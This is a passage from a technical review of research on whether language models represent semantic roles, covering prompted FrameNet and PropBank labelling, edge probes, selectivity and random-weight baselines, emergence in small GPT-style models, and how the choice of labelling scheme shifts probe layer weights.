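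The errors also suggest a problem with the labels. On roughly 6,700 test cases, the fine-tuned Llama made 538 errors and FIDO, an older specialised system, made 519. They had 320 errors in common, compared with about 40 expected if their errors were unrelated. Either FrameNet's definitions leave some choices unclear or some of its annotations are debatable, and in both cases a better model would not help much.

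Chundru and colleagues also had models define frames from their names alone. Llama then chose between definitions with the names hidden, and did slightly better with GPT-4o's definitions (80.0 per cent) than with FrameNet's (78.4 per cent). Chundru and colleagues take this as a sign that models have internalised frame semantics. But names such as Assistance and Mining are ordinary English words, and someone who knew nothing about frame semantics could write a usable definition of either. FrameNet may also have been in GPT-4o's training data.

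### Extracting frame elements

Devasier and colleagues studied a harder task, in which the model receives a sentence with one word marked, the frame that word evokes, a definition of each frame element and some worked examples. It must return the elements with the exact phrases that fill them. In "Your contribution to Goodwill will mean more than you may know", "Your" is the Donor and "to Goodwill" is the Recipient. They measured success with F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds.

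The answer format made a large difference for the same task. JSON, which appears in this table of F1 scores, is a common data format that pairs names with values.

| Answer format | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence copied out with tags around each element | 34.2 | 29.5 | 42.9 |
| Bulleted list | 44.8 | 28.7 | 36.2 |
| JSON with every possible element | 44.0 | 37.6 | 47.3 |
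| JSON with only the elements present | 47.1 | 40.1 | 49.8 |

The instructions mattered even more. When GPT-4o rather than the researchers wrote them, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 47.1 to 22.5, mainly because it began to return elements that do not exist.

Even the best prompted model, GPT-4o, scored only 59.2, and fine-tuning helped far more than a better prompt did. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, scored 45.1 when prompted, 61.9 after training on 5 per cent of the data and 78.5 after training on all of it. The largest Qwen scored 79.4, against 75.5 for the best earlier system with the same training data. Phi-4 could learn from those examples where FrameNet's annotators begin and end a phrase and which participants they mark, though it presumably did not learn much English from them.

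Devasier and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned Phi-4 on frames and frame elements that were missing from the training data. It scored 70.8 on the unseen frames and 51.5 on the unseen frame elements, even though the prompt defined those elements. New frames often reuse familiar elements such as Agent and Time, so the model seems to have learned a set of recurring roles more than a general skill at filling any defined slot. Such a set is closer to VerbNet's roles than to FrameNet's.

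Phi-4 did badly on informal text from Yahoo Answers, scoring 53.3, while SEMAFOR, a system from 2014, scored 57.0. The low score is partly due to errors in the annotations. For example, one labelled phrase starts in the middle of the word "that", at the letters "at".

### Models as FrameNet annotators

An annotator has to find the frame-evoking words as well as label them, so none of these experiments covers the whole job. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025) tests LOME, a program that does both, on 311 sentences of Brazilian television news. LOME is a parser trained on FrameNet annotations, not a chatbot as "LLM" in the title might suggest. It is built on XLM-R, a multilingual encoder in the same family as BERT.

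Five annotators labelled some sentences from scratch and corrected LOME's annotations of others. They accepted 6.6 per cent of its annotations unchanged, edited 65.5 per cent and deleted 19.7 per cent. LOME supplied 34.2 per cent of the minimum number of core frame elements, compared with 95.8 per cent for people working alone. The gap arose mostly because LOME cannot record participants that a sentence leaves out. Recording them is a large part of what makes frames more than a way of tagging phrases. Correcting LOME's annotations saved about two of the 15 minutes that each sentence took from scratch. It also led annotators to use more frames per document, 81 instead of 68.

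Belcavello and colleagues do not think there is always one right label, so they did not score anyone's labels against a set of correct answers. In "Children who started going to school this year", the school can be the Goal of a movement or the Activity the children started. If they are right, a model whose label differs from FrameNet's published one has not necessarily misread the sentence.

### PropBank roles and the prompt

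In early tests, chatbots did poorly at labelling PropBank roles. *Potential and Limitations of LLMs in Capturing Structured Semantics* (Cheng, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested the May 2023 version of ChatGPT on newspaper sentences. The model chose the sense of a marked verb, was given descriptions of that verb's roles and three worked examples, and then labelled the arguments. It scored 40.4 F1, compared with about 90 for supervised systems. It scored nearly 60 on Arg0 and Arg1 but only 12.2 on the label for direction.

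The model only partly explains the low scores. ChatGPT scored 38.6 on a second test set with this method, in which Cheng and colleagues picked the examples at random. *LLMs Can Also Do Well!* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 result of 82.8 for ChatGPT on the same set. Sun and colleagues got that result by searching the labelled data for the sentences most similar to each test sentence and using those as examples. The two groups may have used different versions of ChatGPT, and a model can copy labels from a very similar sentence without much analysis. Still, the 44-point gap means that a low score from a single prompt is very weak evidence of what a model can do.

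FrameBench scores also depend on the prompt, though to a lesser extent. Gemma 4 E2B, a small model, averaged 68.6 in English without written reasoning, with a standard deviation of 21.5 points across the five wordings of the prompt. Chundru and colleagues found that Llama chose the right frame 59.9 per cent of the time when it had to write the frame's name, and 80.1 per cent when it could answer with a letter.

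Li and colleagues built a system that outscored older role labellers on several tests. A program first looks up each word of the sentence in PropBank's files and lists the possible predicates with explanations. The language model then copies the sentence and marks the actual predicates. For each predicate, the program fetches descriptions of its roles, and the model copies the sentence again with tags around the arguments. After each step, the model checks and corrects its output up to three times. On a large English test where the system had to find the predicates itself, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 85.6, against 85.5 for the best earlier system.

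Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. On a Chinese test, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 3.4 with retrieval and self-correction but no training, 80.4 with training alone, and 88.3 with all three. The score of 3.4 probably reflects the model's failure to produce the required output rather than an inability to tell who did what. Copying a sentence with tags was also among the worst formats in Devasier and colleagues' experiments, and even Li and colleagues' fine-tuned model sometimes dropped words while copying. In one English sentence about a country that bought 200,000 tons of sugar, it left out "bought".

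Researchers still work on the older designs, partly because these need little compute to run. Youm and colleagues report that their 2026 labeller, built on BERT-base, keeps comparable accuracy while running ten times faster.

### Knowing a scheme and using it

Cheng and colleagues also gave 20 of their sentences to five university students who had good English but no training in role labelling. Given the same instructions as ChatGPT, the students scored 70.1 F1 to ChatGPT's 48.5. In a sentence about a grandmother who "lugged around her perennial work-in-progress", both the students and ChatGPT mislabelled "around" as a location. The students surely understood that she carried the thing about with her, but they didn't know PropBank's conventions.

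High scores need the same caution. They show that a model has learned the labeling scheme, but the model may not use it when nobody asks for labels. Fine-tuning weakens the evidence further, because the training may have created the ability that the test measures.

A more promising approach is to look for a pattern in a model's answers that the prompt didn't ask for. In *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis*, Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin (2025) had GPT-4o label PropBank roles and judge Dowty's properties, such as volition and change of state, for the same arguments. The two sets of answers were related as Dowty's theory predicts. GPT-4o labelled 90.5 per cent of the arguments it marked as having instigated the event as Arg0, although Arg0 makes up only 31 per cent of the core arguments in the data. The relationship was weaker for patients. GPT-4o labelled 70.8 per cent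 of the arguments that changed state as Arg1, which makes up 49 per cent of the data. Spaulding and colleagues conclude that the model encodes a structure of event roles similar to the one in linguistic theory.

A simpler explanation is that Arg0 and Arg1 already correspond to Dowty's proto-roles, so anyone who answers both kinds of question well will give consistent answers, however they arrive at them. GPT-4o also gave both answers in one response, so the first could have influenced the second.

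If GPT-4o worked out roles from properties, its role errors should tend to come with property errors. Spaulding and colleagues examined 100 role errors and found that only 56 came with an error on any of 16 properties. Telling the model the correct properties in advance should also have helped, but it changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction. This does not rule out that GPT-4o uses such properties internally, since it may already have had the information, but the consistency of its answers can't show whether it does.

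GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on how much of the analysis it had to do itself. It labelled about 94 per cent of core roles correctly when the prompt supplied the predicate, its sense, the argument phrases and the role descriptions. When it had to find all of these itself, fewer than 25 per cent of its answers had the predicate, sense, phrase and role all exactly right. If each of four steps succeeded 70 per cent of the time, all four would succeed only 24 per cent of the time. Spaulding and colleagues read the result as evidence that language models are not yet capable of complex semantic analysis. It is better evidence about GPT-4o, a model from 2024, than about language models in general, and most of the model's difficulty was with the steps before role labelling.

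GPT-4o's remaining role errors suggest that it takes a shortcut by treating the grammatical subject as the agent. Half of the Arg1 arguments that it mislabelled were subjects, the usual position for an agent. In a sentence where computer screens in a trading room "displayed" a share index, it mostly labelled the screens as Arg0, even in runs where it also answered that they had no volition and were not sentient. Counting Dowty's properties would not have led it to that label.

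## Reading roles from frozen models with probes

When a chatbot labels roles, its score depends partly on the prompt, the answer format and how well it has learned PropBank. Probes avoid these problems because the model under study only processes ordinary sentences, and the probe predicts the roles from the model's hidden states.

### How a role probe works

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, introduced a design called edge probing, which several later studies reuse. For semantic roles it works as follows:

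1. Freeze the model. Training changes the probe's weights but not the model's, so the model cannot adapt to the task.
2. Run a sentence through the model and take the hidden states of one predicate and one argument, such as "given" and "Mary" in "Mary was given a book by John". Annotators have already marked both phrases, so the probe does not have to find them.
3. Turn each phrase into a single vector by taking a weighted average of its tokens, and join the two vectors end to end.
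4. Train a small neural network to predict the role from the joined vector. The usual dataset has 66 PropBank labels and about 600,000 labelled pairs for training. For "given" and "Mary" the right answer is Arg2.
5. Score the probe on sentences that were not in its training data.

The probe never receives "was" or "by John". If it can tell that Mary received the book rather than gave it, the model must have moved that information into the hidden states for "given" or "Mary". In a GPT-type model, the hidden state for "Mary" can't reflect the verb, which comes later, but the one for "given" reflects "Mary was", and the probe can combine the two. A high score for such a model therefore doesn't mean that any single hidden state records the role.

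A model has a hidden state for every token at every layer, and researchers rarely know in advance which layer to use. Tenney and colleagues let the probe learn a mixture, a technique that they took from the developers of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell \, h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s_\ell = \frac{\exp(a_\ell)}{\sum_{m=0}^{L} \exp(a_m)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token *i* at layer *ℓ*, and layer 0 holds the word vectors without context. The numbers $a_\ell$ and the overall scale $\gamma$ are learned with the rest of the probe. The second formula turns the $a_\ell$ into positive weights that add up to one, so researchers can read off how much each layer contributes to a task.

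### The scores from 2019

Tenney and colleagues probed BERT, the first GPT and two older networks, ELMo and CoVe. They also trained the same probe on each model's word vectors alone, which don't change with the sentence a word appears in. The table shows F1 scores for role labelling, using the layer mixture for all models except CoVe.

| Model | Word vectors only | With context | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
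| CoVe | 59.7 | 80.4 | 20.7 |
| ELMo | 74.1 | 90.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT | 67.7 | 89.7 | 22.0 |
| BERT-base | 75.4 | 91.3 | 15.9 |
| BERT-large | 76.5 | 92.3 | 15.8 |

A probe on BERT-large scores 92.3, but a probe given only the words in the predicate and the argument already scores 76.5. Many roles are easy to guess from those words. "Yesterday" is nearly always a time, and a book is seldom the giver. Only the 15.8-point difference is evidence that BERT-large tracks who did what to whom.

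Most of that gain comes from core roles such as Arg0 and Arg1, where context raises BERT-large's score from 76.3 to 94.6. For other roles, such as purpose and cause, the score rises only from 76.9 to 86.9. Core roles follow the grammar closely, so a probe could easily read them from a model that represented subjects, objects and passives but little about meaning. Nearby words also help a lot. When Tenney and colleagues let the word-vector probe see two extra words on each side, it reached 80 to 90 per cent of ELMo's performance on core roles.

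Context helped probes much less with Dowty's properties, such as awareness and change of state, than with PropBank roles. On two sets of proto-role annotations, BERT-large improved on its word vectors by 6.2 and 2.5 points. The word vectors already scored about 80 on both, which left less room to improve, but BERT-large still closed only 30 and 14 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 67 per cent for PropBank roles. This is some evidence against the idea that models represent roles as bundles of such properties, and it fits better with the idea that they mostly track grammar.

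### Do roles come after syntax?

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), a second paper from the same year, examined where in BERT each kind of information becomes readable. Older language software worked in stages, finding parts of speech first, then grammatical structure, then semantic roles, and finally which phrases refer to the same thing. Tenney and colleagues used two measures to look for the same order in BERT's layers.

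The simpler measure is the average layer under the mixing weights, $\sum_\ell \ell \, s_\ell$. For the other, they trained a series of probes, where probe *ℓ* could use layers 0 to *ℓ*, and recorded how much each added layer improved the score:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)}), \qquad \bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

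The expected layer is roughly the layer at which the probe first gets an example right, excluding examples it can solve from word vectors and examples it never solves.

In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the two measures put the tasks in the same order as the old software: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles, and then coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing). However, this order is based on averages. In the 24-layer BERT-large, many tasks improved most in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Proto-role properties had no clear location because their mixing weights were spread almost evenly.

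Individual sentences could also depart from the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on BERT's early layers labelled Toronto as a place. In later layers, once the probes identified Toronto as the Arg1 of "smoked" (the thing beaten), they relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team. Tenney and colleagues describe this as BERT revising an earlier decision, but the change was in the probes' labels, and BERT may not have made any decision about Toronto.

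Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the order but disputed the explanation. Tasks differ in how far apart the relevant words are. A person's name is usually two or three words long, while a verb and its argument can be ten words apart. The expected layer for role labelling rises as the test includes more distant pairs, so a task may seem to belong to a later layer just because its relevant words are farther apart.

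Grammatical dependencies and names are the clearest case. When examples are of similar length, dependencies have the lower expected layer in every range of lengths. But if all the dependencies span nine or more words and all the names span three to five, names have the lower expected layer. By changing the mix of lengths for each of seven tasks, including role labelling, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings. Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so the data still rule out most orders, but a single published ranking depends as much on the test sentences as on BERT.

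The general idea that language models process syntax before meaning has survived. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) calls it an emerging consensus and partially confirms it with a different method. This is modest support for the idea in the case of semantic roles. Even if roles become readable a few layers after grammatical relations, the model need not compute the roles from those relations, and the layer where a probe finds roles also depends on the annotation scheme.

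### Why a high score can mislead

A probe trained on hundreds of thousands of examples can learn a lot on its own. If the hidden state at "book" only identifies the word, the probe can memorise which label usually goes with "book". Its score would then reflect its own training more than anything the model had computed about the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in all sentences. For example, "book" might always be labelled an adverb. These labels have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

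One test used probes to read parts of speech from the first layer of ELMo above its word vectors. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of its inputs, scored 97.2 per cent on real labels and 71.2 per cent on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5. It had far more room to memorise labels but was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real ones. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy.

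Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have looked better only because individual words are easier to recognise there. The same problem could affect any claim about which layer roles appear in.

Control tasks also have limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that a model's hidden states contain word identity, so a probe's success on random labels depends partly on information in those states. One of its probes scored 74.5 per cent on random part-of-speech labels and looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang also built their control tasks for parts of speech and grammatical dependencies, not for semantic roles. A version for roles would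 have to give random labels to pairs of words, such as "given" with "Mary", because the same word can be an Agent in one sentence and a Recipient in another.

Besides memorising words, a probe could do well on roles by using only word order, because the phrase just before an active verb in English is usually the Agent. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often for states from early in the reasoning, so position alone could help a probe predict success. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, so they were using more than position. Researchers could do the same for roles by shuffling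 labels among arguments in the same position relative to their verbs.

High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe succeeds by memorising word labels, but a probe that relies on word order could easily have high selectivity too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review that still presents selectivity as the standard check, therefore goes too far in taking a high value to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

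### Comparing with an untrained model

Another check is to run the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. Even an untrained network mixes information from neighbouring words into each hidden state, and a good probe can use it. Any advantage of the trained model over this copy must come from what it learned in training.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, report that a probe on ELMo's first layer assigned the correct semantic role to 91.9 per cent of arguments. Accuracy was 84.4 per cent with random weights in that layer and 81.1 per cent with word vectors alone. So a network that had learned nothing about context provided about 3 of the 11 points that context seemed to add.

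Voita and Titov think accuracy is the wrong measure, because it ignores how complex the probe is and how many examples it needs. They suggest counting the bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The count includes the bits needed to describe the probe or, in another version, the extra bits used while the probe is still learning from the labels sent so far. If the labels follow a clear pattern in the hidden states, a simple probe can learn them from few examples and the message is short. In one test on parts of speech, a probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels took 267 kilobits to send and the real ones took 163.

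For semantic roles too, the message is shorter with the trained model, but the size of the difference depends on how the length is counted. Encoding the labels took 212 kilobits with trained ELMo and 365 with the random copy when the count included training, and 228 and 306 when it included a description of the probe.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, blame the test data instead. In 32 per cent of the role-labelling test items, the same words appear in the training data and always with the same label, so a probe can label these items correctly by memorising the training data. After they removed these items, a linear probe scored 67.8 per cent on BERT and 44.5 per cent on a copy of BERT with random weights. A probe with a hidden layer scored 80.3 and 51.1 per cent on the same two models.

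These gaps are good evidence that training makes roles more readable, but removing the repeated items barely widened them. Based on the drops that Ray Choudhury and Kalra report, the linear probe's gap was about 22 points before the removal and 23 after it. Repeated items distorted the part-of-speech results far more.

The random copies of ELMo and BERT score so differently partly because the two studies randomised different amounts of the model. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised the layers above them, while Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomised all of BERT. Only the first baseline separates what a model has learned about sentences from what it has learned about words, which matters because a word's semantic role depends on the sentence.

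A trained model can pass all these checks without using the information. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared probe results with behaviour in 32 models. The accuracy with which a probe read grammatical structure from a model did not predict the model's performance on tests of grammar. The study covered syntax, but nothing suggests that probes for semantic roles would predict behaviour any better.

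### Do roles come from pretraining?

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) tried to separate what a model learns about roles through ordinary text from what it learns through role annotations. They trained four GPT-style models from scratch on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. The models have between 0.4 and 57 million parameters, excluding word and position vectors, so even the largest is tiny by current standards.

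In the QA-SRL test, the model receives a question such as "Who took a walk?", a separator token, and then the sentence "The dog took a long walk in the park". The question comes first so that a left-to-right model can use it when processing the sentence. Two learned vectors score every token as a possible start or end of the answer, here "the dog". The F1 score measures the word overlap between the predicted and correct answers. Because the model has to find the phrase itself, these scores are not comparable with those from edge probing.

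Griffiths and Musolesi compared three conditions. In the untrained condition, the transformer layers keep their random starting weights. In the frozen condition, they keep the weights learned from Wikipedia. In full fine-tuning, they start with those learned weights and then change along with everything else. The table gives average F1 scores over five runs.

| | Tiny | Small | Base | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
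| Transformer parameters | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
| Untrained | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Frozen | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Emergence score | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The emergence score is the share of the possible improvement over an untrained model that the frozen model already achieves:

$$E = \frac{F1_{\text{frozen}} - F1_{\text{untrained}}}{F1_{\text{full}} - F1_{\text{untrained}}}$$

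For the largest model this is (44.7 − 26.1) / (65.8 − 26.1) = 18.6 / 39.7, or 0.47. For the smallest it is 12.2 / 20.4, or 0.60.

The emergence score falls with model size even though larger frozen models do better. From the smallest model to the largest, the frozen model's lead over the untrained one grows from 12.2 to 18.6 points, while the fully fine-tuned model's lead grows from 20.4 to 39.7. Larger models learn more from the role annotations, so pretraining accounts for a smaller share of the fully fine-tuned model's lead.

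### How frozen were the frozen models?

In the frozen condition, Griffiths and Musolesi froze the transformer layers but kept training the word vectors. During pretraining, the models had never seen the separator token used to divide a question from a sentence, so they might otherwise have failed to tell the two apart. This setup is very different from a typical linear probe because the vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, which gave the smallest model nearly 4 million trainable parameters in its word vectors and only 0.4 million frozen ones in its layers.

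Griffiths and Musolesi reply that word vectors cannot solve the task alone. "The dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog" contain the same word vectors, so only the frozen layers can provide the context needed to distinguish them. The untrained models also had trainable word vectors, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But new word vectors change the input to the frozen layers, and may cause them to do something they did not do before.

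They ran two further tests to deal with this. In one, they trained a separate linear probe on each layer of the pretrained models, using 500 examples and leaving the word vectors unchanged. F1 ranged from 10 to 26 per cent across layers and model sizes, although a later analysis of training checkpoints gives 30.8 per cent for the best layer of the largest model. Griffiths and Musolesi take these scores to confirm that role information emerges in pretraining.

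The controls for these layer probes are too weak for that conclusion. Griffiths and Musolesi compared the transformer layers with the word vectors, which scored about 10 points lower, and with earlier checkpoints, where scores levelled off within the first 10 to 20 epochs. They report no untrained model or control task for these probes. A copy of ELMo with random weights also scored higher than ELMo's word vectors, so beating word vectors does not prove learning. In the main experiment, untrained models scored about 25, perhaps because answers are more common in some parts of a sentence than in others. The two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but a layer probe that scores 20 needs its own baseline.

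The layer probes do not establish where roles are located either, because the best layer varies between models. Griffiths and Musolesi repeated the probes on two other model families, GPT-2 and Pythia. The best layer was 92 per cent of the way up in the smaller GPT-2 and 71 per cent in the larger one, but 17 to 42 per cent in three Pythia models.

The stricter test has a proper baseline. Griffiths and Musolesi trained only the separator's word vector and the part that picks the answer.

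| | Tiny | Small | Base | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 23.9 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Untrained | 24.4 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| Difference | −0.5 | +0.5 | +2.7 | +3.6 |
| p-value | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Pretraining made a statistically significant difference only in the two largest models, and the difference was small. With these figures, the emergence score of the largest model drops from 0.47 to about 0.10. The trend also reverses, since the score is now close to zero for the two smallest models and rises with size.

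Griffiths and Musolesi argue that this test is too strict for small models, because a single trainable token has to prepare two to four layers for an unfamiliar task. The two tables partly support this argument. Training the word vectors raised the largest pretrained model's score from 31.6 to 44.7 but did not improve the untrained model's. The pretrained layers must contain something useful that random layers lack. It could be knowledge of semantic roles that the models could not apply to an unfamiliar format, or a more general ability to combine words that the new word vectors adapted to this task.

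The models may also have been trained on too little text. The largest was trained on about 1.8 different tokens per parameter, compared with the roughly 20 that researchers usually recommend, and Griffiths and Musolesi list it as not yet converged at its last checkpoint. For that model, pretraining on Wikipedia added between 3.6 and 18.6 points, depending on how much retraining of the word vectors one allows.

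## How the labelling scheme changes what a probe finds

Most of the probes described so far predicted PropBank labels, which follow grammar closely. When a probe finds PropBank roles just after syntax in BERT's layers, the cause could be the model or the labels. Researchers can tell which by keeping the model and sentences fixed and changing only the labels, as Kuznetsov and Gurevych did in 2020.

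### The same arguments under three schemes

SemLink maps PropBank's English annotations to VerbNet and FrameNet roles. Kuznetsov and Gurevych used it to get about 23,900 English arguments labelled in all three schemes. For German, they used SR3de, a corpus with about 5,500 arguments labelled in the same schemes. Both sets contain only core roles.

They probed multilingual BERT, a version of BERT-base that Google trained on text in many languages. Their probe was a stripped-down edge probe without a hidden layer. It gives each role *r* the score

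$$s_r = u_r \cdot h_{\text{pred}} + v_r \cdot h_{\text{arg}}$$

and picks the role with the highest score. Here $h_{\text{pred}}$ and $h_{\text{arg}}$ are the hidden states of the predicate and the argument, each mixed over the layers, and $u_r$ and $v_r$ are weights that the probe learns for that role. The probe learned one set of layer weights for the predicate and another for the argument, so the researchers could check whether it relied on different layers for the two. They didn't tell it the verb's sense.

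The table shows the number of labels, the accuracy in per cent, and the average layer under each set of mixing weights. The untrained model is a copy of multilingual BERT with random weights.

| | Labels | Trained | Untrained | Predicate layer | Argument layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English PropBank | 5 | 96 | 67 | 5.47 | 6.11 |
| English VerbNet | 23 | 94 | 47 | 4.28 | 6.05 |
| English FrameNet | 189 | 92 | 18 | 4.36 | 6.16 |
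| German PropBank | 10 | 71 | 49 | 5.18 | 6.12 |
| German VerbNet | 29 | 73 | 30 | 5.24 | 6.06 |
| German FrameNet | 300 | 59 | 10 | 5.13 | 5.75 |

Accuracy alone hardly distinguishes the three English schemes. The untrained model's scores differ widely because five labels are easier to guess than 189, but training removes almost the same share of its errors under each scheme (88, 89 and 90 per cent).

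The layer weights are less uniform. For English arguments, the average layer is nearly the same for all three probes, but for English predicates it is more than one layer lower for the VerbNet and FrameNet probes than for the PropBank probe.

### Anchor tasks

An average layer of 4.28 is hard to interpret by itself, so Kuznetsov and Gurevych trained the same kind of probe on simpler tasks, which they call anchor tasks, for comparison. In English, the probe for a word's position in the sentence has an average layer of 3.13. The averages are 4.80 for the word itself, 4.99 for its dictionary form and 5.29 for parts of speech. For grammatical relations such as subject and object, the average is 5.36 for the governing word and 5.57 for the dependent one.

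Two tasks can have the same average layer and still use different layers. If one relies almost entirely on layer 5 and the other splits its weight between layers 0 and 10, both average 5. Kuznetsov and Gurevych therefore compared the full sets of weights using Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{\ell} p_\ell \log \frac{p_\ell}{q_\ell}$$

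Here $p_\ell$ and $q_\ell$ are the weights on layer *ℓ* for two tasks. The divergence is zero if the weights are identical and grows as they become more different.

In English, the argument weights for all three schemes and the predicate weights for PropBank resemble those for parts of speech and grammatical relations. The predicate weights for VerbNet and FrameNet instead resemble those for the word itself and its dictionary form.

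The definitions of the labels explain this difference. In "Kim bought the book" and "Sascha sold the books", PropBank labels both subjects Arg0, while FrameNet labels Kim a Buyer and Sascha a Seller. A probe can tell from the argument that each is the subject, but it needs information about the verb to choose between Buyer and Seller. In the formula, the predicate term can raise the scores of all the roles that go with "bought", and the argument term can pick one of them. The verb narrows the choice much less in PropBank, because most verbs have an Arg0 and an Arg1. The grammatical distinction between active and passive is probably more useful there. VerbNet would label both Kim and Sascha as Agents, but its roles also depend on the verb's class, so the subject of "saw" is an Experiencer.

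Kuznetsov and Gurevych also say that the VerbNet probe uses deeper, more syntactic layers for the predicate than the FrameNet probe does, which would fit VerbNet's grammatical verb classes. Their averages don't support this, since VerbNet's average is slightly lower (4.28 against 4.36).

These results also qualify the finding by Tenney and colleagues that roles come after syntax. The order holds for arguments in English under every labelling scheme, but for predicates it depends on the scheme. The VerbNet and FrameNet averages for predicates are lower even than the average for parts of speech. Kuznetsov and Gurevych conclude that the pipeline holds within role labelling, since older role-labelling software also identified the verb's sense before labelling its arguments.

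### How far to trust the layer weights

Mixing weights are an indirect measure of which layers matter. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) points out that the probe tunes them only on its training data, so they don't show which layers matter for new sentences. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, also found that if the hidden states in one layer consist of much smaller numbers than those in other layers, the probe may give that layer a large weight just to compensate. This happens in XLNet, a relative of BERT whose word vectors are very small. The sizes are fairly even across BERT's layers, though Fayyaz and colleagues warn that even minor differences could affect conclusions.

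Neither problem easily explains the gap between the English schemes. All three probes receive the same hidden states, so any distortion from the size of those states should affect the probes equally. The word pairs are also identical, so the distance between predicate and argument, which Slobodkin and colleagues showed can reorder tasks, should affect them equally too. But the gap is only about one layer out of 12, and Kuznetsov and Gurevych give no margin of error for it.

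The landmarks also have to come from the same model. Fayyaz and colleagues probed each layer of BERT and two related models separately. Linguistic information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in later layers in ELECTRA. A statement such as "roles are in layer 6" therefore doesn't carry over from one model to another, although "roles are in the same layers as grammatical relations" might.

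### The German PropBank labels

In German, the average predicate layer for the PropBank probe is between those for VerbNet and FrameNet. All three are close to the German figure for dictionary forms (5.09) and well below the one for grammatical relations (about 6.0).

Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute this to the history of the labels. English PropBank's numbers are roughly consistent across similar verbs, but researchers produced the German numbers by converting FrameNet annotation to PropBank-style labels in a partly automatic process. The German numbers therefore retain FrameNet's distinctions. They are consistent within a frame but not necessarily between frames, so a probe has to identify a verb's frame before it can assign the right number.

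This explanation is plausible, but German and English also differ in word order and case marking. Kuznetsov and Gurevych discount these differences because results on the other tasks are similar in the two languages, apart from a general tendency to use deeper layers in German. The German probes were also trained on less than a quarter as much data as the English ones and were much less accurate, so their layer weights may be less reliable. A cleaner test would be to renumber the English arguments frame by frame while keeping the sentences the same. If Kuznetsov and Gurevych are right, the layer weights for predicates should then shift towards the layers used for word identity.

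### Proto-role properties one by one

Kuznetsov and Gurevych also used a separate probe for each of the 11 properties in the English proto-role corpus. These probes predict an annotator's rating rather than a label. The score is *R*², the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions account for. A probe that always predicted the average rating would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

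| Property | Group | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient | Proto-Agent | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Aware of being involved | Proto-Agent | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Acts by choice | Proto-Agent | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Instigates the event | Proto-Agent | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Exists as a physical object | Proto-Agent | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Changes location | Proto-Agent | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Stationary | Proto-Patient | 0.39 | 0.05 |
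| Changes state | Proto-Patient | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Changes possession | Proto-Patient | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Created | Proto-Patient | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Destroyed | Proto-Patient | 0.11 | 0.00 |

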